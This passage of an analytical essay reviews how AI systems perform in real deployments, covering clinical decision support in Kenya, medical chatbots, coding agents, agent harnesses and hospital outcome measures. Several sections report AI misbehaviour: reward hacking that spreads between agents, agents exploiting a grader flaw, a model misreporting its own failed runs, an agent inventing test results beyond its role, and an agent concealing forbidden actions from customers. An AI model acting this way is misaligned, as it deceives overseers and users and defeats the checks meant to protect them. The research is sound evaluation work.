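In the first version, officers clicked a button when they wanted advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of these visits and contained invented or inaccurate facts in 3.4%. In 7.8% it included a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. In 362 visits they kept a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful advice.

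Of the tool's 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. Of the 547 notes that started with a safety problem, the tool helped to remove or reduce the danger in 118 (22%). Officers seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good, but the two percentages are hard to compare. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the tool had mostly left something out, for instance by endorsing a mistake the officer had already written down. An officer can follow such advice by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires a change. The review also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the tool made patients safer.

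Penda then rebuilt the harness around the same model. The second version ran automatically whenever an officer moved on from an important field in the record. It showed a green tick, a yellow bell, or a red pop-up that the officer had to acknowledge. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 40,000 visits to officers with and without it from January to April 2025. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

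The effect depended on how the tool was deployed as well as on the model. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, partly because the tool was slow. Penda made it faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and over the next seven weeks treatment errors were 12.7% lower than in the comparison group. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so testing it alone would not have revealed any such change.

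Some of the reduction in errors may reflect better-written notes rather than better care. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to add missing details to them. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes in place of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because the officers had revised their notes in response to another language model. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

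Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Outcome measures can mislead too. Among patients who received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Patients may have gone elsewhere when an officer correctly refused them a drug they wanted. If Penda judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere, it could reward bad prescribing.

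### The randomized trial

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial of the tool's second version, run from April to July 2025. It assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and its main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The physicians who classified these events didn't know which officers had the tool.

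| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first three rows, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last. More diagnoses of high blood pressure are better only if they are correct.

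The notes clearly improved, but researchers detected no change in the decisions they checked, such as antibiotic prescriptions. This fits the suspicion that some of the benefit was in documentation, though the interval for antibiotics is too wide to confirm this or rule it out.

Officers also still ignored much of the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. Most patients in primary care recover anyway. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so better decisions could have improved the outcome for only a few.

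### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Without adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often when officers had the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than when they did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool.

The likely reason is that the investigators randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the tool would look worse in the raw comparison even if it had no effect.

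An invented example with two clinics reproduces the trial's raw percentages:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| High-risk clinic | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, but the tool's group has more failures overall because most of its patients attend the high-risk clinic. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

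To adjust for such differences, the trial's statistical model gives each clinic and each officer a separate baseline failure rate and estimates how far the tool shifts the odds from those baselines. The clinic baselines correct for most of the uneven mix. The officer baselines can't correct for differences between officers, because no officer worked both with and without the tool. They mainly widen the confidence interval, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

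The adjusted estimate is the better one, because the tool can't affect which clinic a patient attends. But it is fragile, because the trial recorded 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. Researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other group, and a few unrecorded failures among them could change the estimate noticeably.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

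The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The trial shows that a large benefit is unlikely and a large increase in failures even less likely, but it doesn't show that the tool has no effect.

The investigators chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had. This estimate uses the sample-size formula applied earlier to hospitals and the trial's own allowance for similar results among one officer's patients. Detecting a difference in rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients, according to later calculations.

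A small benefit could still be worth having. Penda receives about 400,000 visits a year, so preventing 5 failures per 1,000 visits would prevent 2,000 a year. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, or 8 dollars per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient, which more than covers the cost of the model, though not the cost of building and maintaining the software. Penda could reasonably keep the tool and collect more data, but a health ministry hoping for a visible fall in treatment failures would have much less reason to buy it.

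### Medical chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with people who, unlike clinical officers, mostly lack the training to judge a diagnosis. From August to October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK were given descriptions of somebody falling ill at home. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used chatbots running GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

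When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

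The correct answer was lost at two points. The first was before the model gave any advice:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full description | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The model with the lowest score in the first column has the highest score in the second, but the scores in the second column are too close to rank the models. A buyer who chose a chatbot by the first column could not be sure of getting the best one for patients.

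The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

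Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about other benchmarks that rely on simulated patients, such as *PatientAgentBench*.

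The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. People who are actually sick might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models are also two years old. A newer model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss, but this study does not show whether it would.

People with some medical training may benefit more from the same kind of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with a model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of students with a model were right, compared with none of those without one. Here the model's ability carried over to its users, perhaps because medical students know which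 findings to enter and can recognise a plausible answer. The trial used written cases, so it didn't measure any benefit to patients.

### Experienced programmers

In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, AI slowed down experienced programmers, even though they could run the code it gave them. METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

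METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who had returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

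The same thing could happen in trials of other popular tools, because users who are convinced that a tool works no longer accept random assignment that might take it away. Many cardiologists objected to a placebo group before CAST for the same reason, but the trial showed that the drugs they trusted increased deaths. METR thinks programmers are probably right that AI helps them, and that it was saving them more time by early 2026 than a year earlier.

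Evidence from later in 2026 shows large increases in output but lacks a randomized comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each contribution to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their active days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

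Anthropic's staff reportedly merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The amount of code is an intermediate measure, so it can rise much faster than the research it supports. Still, an increase this large would be hard to explain if the slowdown of early 2025 had persisted among these engineers.

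### Passing tests and doing the job

METR's review of code changes that had passed automated tests helps explain the early slowdown. If maintainers would reject about half of such changes, a programmer who uses an agent must spend time finding and fixing the faults. The review covered models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

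Maintainers' judgements also vary, so METR measured their strictness by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points, which would have made the agents look considerably worse than they were.

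OpenAI points out that tests can also reject valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked, which suggests that undeserved passes are the bigger problem on SWE-bench Verified.

Much stronger models still fall short on whole jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November 2026, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, and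 found that none met the standard for employees.

A model that scores 65% may save an employee less than 65% of their work, because a person still has to find and correct the mistakes, and for some tasks this may take as long as starting again. The time saved can therefore stay small while scores rise, and then jump when the model becomes good enough to use without corrections. This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step.

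Epoch also removed the chart task from its evaluation. That makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but the average now leaves out a clear success. If Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, its score could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

### Why similar tools can have different effects

Trials of similar AI tools can produce different results even when the models are equally good. Suppose researchers run three randomized trials of AI tutors. In the first, teachers lead the sessions, and maths scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. In the second, schools add a tutor to an online course that students already use, and scores hardly change. In the third, university students use a tutor as they please, and their final grades fall.

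Nobody could attribute these invented results to the models, because so much else differs. Teachers who lead the sessions make sure that students use the tutor. If students in the online course seldom open it, their scores are little evidence of how well it teaches, but they do show what a school can expect from simply making a tutor available. The university students might have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but lower grades alone couldn't confirm this.

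The trials also differ in their comparison groups and the outcomes they measure. A tutor can add more for students who have little other help than for those who already have a good online course. A final grade can include homework and attendance, which a maths test doesn't measure.

To find out how much the teacher matters, researchers would have to randomly assign classes in the same schools to use the same tutor either in teacher-led sessions or on their own.

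### Would AI do better without doctors?

One possible response to doctors ignoring good advice from AI is to let the AI treat patients by itself. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argue for something close to this in a JAMA commentary, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI already equals or exceeds physicians on several core medical tasks and may soon provide better care alone than physicians do, with or without AI. Some experiments support the claim that AI can do better alone than with a physician. In one cited by Bean and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both.

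The physician Sumant Ranji drew on quality improvement, the field that grew out of work like Donabedian's, in his reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that many of the studies that favour AI measure separate processes, such as gathering information or choosing a diagnosis, and often use simulated patients. Hospitals learned over decades that better scores on such measures don't necessarily mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failure did not.

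Ranji is right that success on separate tasks doesn't establish better care. But he overstates the result of the Kenya trial when he writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure, because the trial could not rule out a useful reduction. The trial also tested officers who had an AI adviser, not an AI working alone. Emanuel and Khosla could cite the same trial to support their position, because the officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, even though most of the alerts were sound.

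The disagreement depends largely on whether clinicians block more bad advice than good. In the review of the first AI Consult, they did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, but they kept a risky plan in 362 visits where the tool had offered help. These counts seem to favour autonomy, but they don't reflect how serious each harm was, and a single dangerous prescription can matter more than many small improvements. The clinicians also examined the patients and wrote the notes the advice relied on. An autonomous system would have to get that information from the patients, which is the step where participants in Bean and colleagues' study first went wrong.

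A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign patients to clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, or AI alone with an emergency backup, and measure their health afterwards. If failure rates were as low as those in Kenya, the trial would need tens of thousands of patients. It would also be hard to justify ethically until smaller studies had shown that an AI working alone can safely question and examine real patients.

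## Why good parts can make a bad system

Participants in the chatbot study lost some correct diagnoses by leaving out symptoms and others by passing over the right suggestion. Losses at successive steps compound. In the simplest model, a run succeeds only if all of its *N* steps succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, so the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. With ten steps at 98% each, a run succeeds about 82% of the time. At 99% per step, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a run's chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

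In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to time. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure per minute of work, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

Ord changed his mind in 2026, after analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a 50% risk on the other half. Overall, 30% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, although the risk within each task never changed. Evaluators need repeated runs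 of the same task to tell whether the risk falls within tasks or the pattern comes from the mixture.

### When steps do not fail independently

Suppose each of ten steps fails in 2% of runs, and a run succeeds only if every step does. Multiplying the ten success rates gives an expected success rate of 82%. If unreadable referrals cause all the failures, the ten steps fail in the same runs, and 98% of runs succeed. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, 80% succeed. So a shared cause of failure makes a chain of steps more reliable than the multiplication predicts.

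A backup check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first check. Suppose a hospital has two checks on its bookings, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, both miss only 4%. But suppose one wrong booking in ten comes from a referral that names the wrong clinic, which neither check can detect. If each check still misses 20% overall, and the two are independent on the other wrong bookings, both miss about 11%.

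Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent in the ten-step example repaired half of its errors, each step would in effect succeed 99% of the time, and the whole run would succeed 90% of the time. Recovery must be common in practice. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made about 190 model calls per task in one harness and still solved 52% of a set of hard command-line tasks. If a single bad call always ruined a run, the model would have needed to get about 99.7% of its calls right to reach that score.

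Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones. For most models, the drop was steeper than it would be if steps failed independently, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in their errors. However, longer tasks may simply contain harder steps. Success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks, at 52%.

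Multiplying the steps' success rates doesn't require assuming the steps are independent if evaluators measure each step in runs where every earlier step succeeded. Tests with frozen inputs are meant to do this, but they work only if the inputs resemble what the earlier parts of the real system produce. A team at Stanford observed the effects of a mismatch.

### Combining the best model for each task

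*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (an inflammation of the large bowel). The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks: choosing examinations and tests, classifying laboratory values as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses.

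The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts. Eight models each did all three tasks alone on 1,190 other cases, and the researchers picked the best scorer on each task. The information-gathering score was the share of recommended kinds of test that the model requested, divided by the number of tests it ordered. A model also had to request more than half of the recommended kinds.

| Task | Best scorer | Runner-up |
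|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | GPT-4o, 0.107 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.097 |
| Interpreting laboratory values | GPT-4.1, 85.4% | GPT-4o, 84.2% |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 78.0% | GPT-4o, 76.5% |

The researchers then compared 34 systems on the remaining 1,190 cases: the eight models working alone and 26 teams with a separate agent for each task. The team made of the three winners diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly and ranked 31st. The best team, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, reached 77.4%.

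Most of the failures occurred when GPT-4o handed cases to Gemini. GPT-4o stopped gathering information too early in 7.1% of cases, often without the scans needed to recognise pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and invented the results. This happened in 165 cases (13.9%), while the best team invented results in 5 (0.4%). Among the 174 patients whom only the best team diagnosed correctly, the team of winners had invented results for 81 and gathered too little information for another 63.

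When Gemini worked alone, it could order a missing test and receive the result. In the team it couldn't, because cases moved only from gathering to diagnosis. Its tendency to order missing tests probably helped it score highest on the diagnosis evaluation, but became dangerous in the team.

### Was it a paradox?

Bedi and colleagues' tables suggest that much of the gap arose simply because GPT-4o was a poor choice for gathering information. The researchers conclude instead that the models were incompatible with each other and that component scores can't capture this.

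| Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 77.3% |

In each of these comparisons, replacing GPT-4o as the gatherer and changing nothing else raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points. All seven teams in which GPT-4o gathered the information scored below 72%. One of those teams was made entirely of GPT-4o, so incompatibility between different models can't be the reason for its low score.

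GPT-4o won the gathering test because the score rewarded ordering few tests. Across the 34 systems, this score had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses (−0.06). GPT-4o's behavior also changed in its new role, from requesting 64% of the recommended kinds of test when working alone on the selection cases to 46% as a specialist gatherer. The lower rate would have disqualified it under the researchers' own rule. A second component test, with the prompt and role it would have in the team, would have revealed the problem.

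The other leads were small. Gemini's 1.5-point lead in diagnosis could easily be due to chance, given 1,190 cases. The 77.4% figure also somewhat favors the rival team, because that team was the best of many on the same cases used to measure its accuracy. The median accuracy of the other 25 teams was 73.2%, about 5.5 points higher than that of the team made up of the winners.

Some incompatibility remains. When GPT-4o did the gathering and GPT-4.1 the interpreting, Gemini diagnosed fewer patients correctly than Claude (70.6%) or Llama (71.9%), although it had beaten both when each worked alone. How the work is divided can matter even more than which models are combined. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74% alone but 54% as a team of three copies, while o3-mini, which had ordered almost no tests when working alone, rose from 63% to 77%.

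The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the cases come from one hospital, so the 13.9% rate of invented results is weak evidence about current systems. The selection mistake could happen with any model, because it came from testing a part in one role and using it in another.

### Models and harnesses

More recent experiments test whether a model's score carries over from one harness to another. In statistics, two factors interact if the effect of changing one depends on the other. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and found a large interaction on Terminal-Bench 4:

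| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by 7.9 points in the OpenHands harness but trails by 30.2 in PI. If the model and harness each contributed a fixed amount to the score, Claude's lead would be the same in both. Because the model's contribution depends on the harness, it is hard to divide the credit between them.

Judging from the logs, such differences seem to arise from harness settings that don't look unreasonable by themselves. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the run indefinitely. This hardly affects GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and this ended 48 runs in which the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit with a required field missing. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but had written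 no code when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

Strong models may be less sensitive to the harness on some tasks. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in nine harnesses. On a web-research benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 56% and 58% in all nine, while GLM-5.3 ranged from 6% to 39%. But on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 35% to 85%. It scored highest there in Claude SDK, while GLM-5.3 did best in Google ADK. The study gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between harnesses may be due to chance.

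A model and harness can also work badly together even when every run ends normally. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 ended all its runs on a set of office tasks normally in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it scored 70, although only 88% of its runs ended normally. Two other models scored about 60 in Codex CLI, so that harness was not generally bad at these tasks.

Chance explains some of the published differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Averaged over four models on a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and a much simpler harness differed by 0.2 points. Some pairings of model and harness still stood out. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses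 by 8–9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

These results count against the broad claim in Zhang and colleagues' position paper that the harness is the larger source of variation on long tasks, but they fit the narrower claim that particular pairings of model and harness can perform very badly. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit of a good match by choosing a harness for each of ten models on one set of tasks and testing the choices on another. Compared with using one harness for all the models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. For most buyers, then, avoiding a bad pairing is probably more important than searching for the best one.

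Averages can hide large effects on safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the software around the model explained 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, but changing that software moved one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's surroundings can include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents cheat more after seeing others do it, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome and analysis in writing before each experiment, so he could not pick whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

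Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

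The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate. Team agents were also told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were told this and shown an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents in the 94% comparison also saw whatever their live teammates happened to submit. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record himself. Going from none to one still had a very large effect, raising cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

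An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. This suggests that agents learned from the record both a working way to cheat and what the system would accept. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had been accepted.

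In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating therefore does not always spread, even when somebody plants a cheat.

About 80% of the sessions used gpt-5.6-luna, and the results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because no honest solution could pass. Still, agents can start cheating without a researcher planting the first cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes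 the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Measuring how much agents influence each other is harder outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

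An evaluator who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7%, which would have been a poor guide to how a team with a shared record behaves. But the evaluator could find the problem without running a whole team. In many of his experiments, Vaid gave an agent a record prepared in advance and looked at what it submitted. A component test can do the same if its inputs include other agents' work, some of it cheats that were accepted. Evaluators do need to run the full team to learn how often a first cheat appears and how far it spreads.

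### Checks that make a system safer than its model

Checks can also make a system behave better than its model would alone. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. In one version of the harness, a second copy of the same model reviewed every message and every action that would change a record, and could block them. This cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%. Wrongful refusals stayed at about 1.5%, although Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would block more legitimate requests. The main drawback was that the models had to process 1.8 times as much input text.

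Agents correctly handled 66.7% of cases involving the rule that customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days, with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that the reviewer miscounted days in the same way as the agent, which is the shared-cause problem that weakens backups. This is plausible but not certain, because the reviewer did help with a 13-month limit on refund claims, raising correct handling from 69% to 88%. An obvious remedy is to have ordinary code count the days, since it would not share the model's arithmetic errors.

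Human reviewers make different mistakes from models, so they should catch some that a second copy of the model misses. If the booking agent gives the wrong urgency in 5% of cases and clerks catch 60% of those, the error reaches patients in 2% of cases. The clinical officers in Kenya protected patients in this way when they did not act on some of AI Consult's harmful recommendations.

However, reviewers need to see what the agent did. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's bank, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. A supervisor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Similarly, clerks who read only the agent's summary of a referral would miss a symptom that the summary left out. The hospital should therefore measure how many of the agent's own mistakes the clerks catch in their normal work to find out how much protection they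 add, because their success with obvious errors planted by a tester could be much higher.

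## Attribution: which part caused the outcome

Attribution means deciding how much of an outcome is due to each part of a system. A hospital does this when it counts how many of its AI agent's mistakes the clerks catch. Hospitals have worked on attribution for longer than AI developers have, because a patient's survival depends on the illness, on luck and on many members of staff.

### Observed and expected deaths

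Hospitals with sicker patients have more deaths even if their care is equally good. To allow for this, analysts fit a statistical model to patients from all hospitals and use it to estimate each patient's risk of death from recorded facts such as age, sex and severity of illness. The sum of these risks over one hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. Dividing the observed deaths by the expected deaths gives the observed-to-expected ratio. Here are two invented hospitals with 100 patients each:

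| | District hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk of death | 80 | 20 |
| Patients with a 20% risk of death | 20 | 80 |
| Expected deaths | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| Observed deaths | 7 | 15 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.25 | 0.91 |

The referral hospital has the better ratio despite having twice as many deaths. The district hospital's ratio of 1.25 is weak evidence of poor care, because with 5.6 expected deaths, chance alone would produce seven or more about a third of the time. Expected deaths are also based on the average hospital, so if care were poor everywhere, a typical hospital would still have a ratio of 1.

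The ratio of observed to expected deaths depends on which illnesses staff record. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients* (Khoo, Lim and Lai, 2024) includes a study in which a pocket card reminded hospital doctors to document six common illnesses that patients already had on admission. Documentation increased and the hospital's quality scores improved. Recording more illnesses raises the number of expected deaths and so lowers the ratio, even if treatment doesn't change.

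Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. One study that Pitches and colleagues reviewed also adjusted for conditions that doctors diagnosed later in the stay, and the differences in mortality between hospitals shrank. But poor care may cause some of those conditions. If a patient catches an infection on the ward, adjusting for it means that the resulting harm no longer counts against the hospital.

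### The case-mix adjustment fallacy

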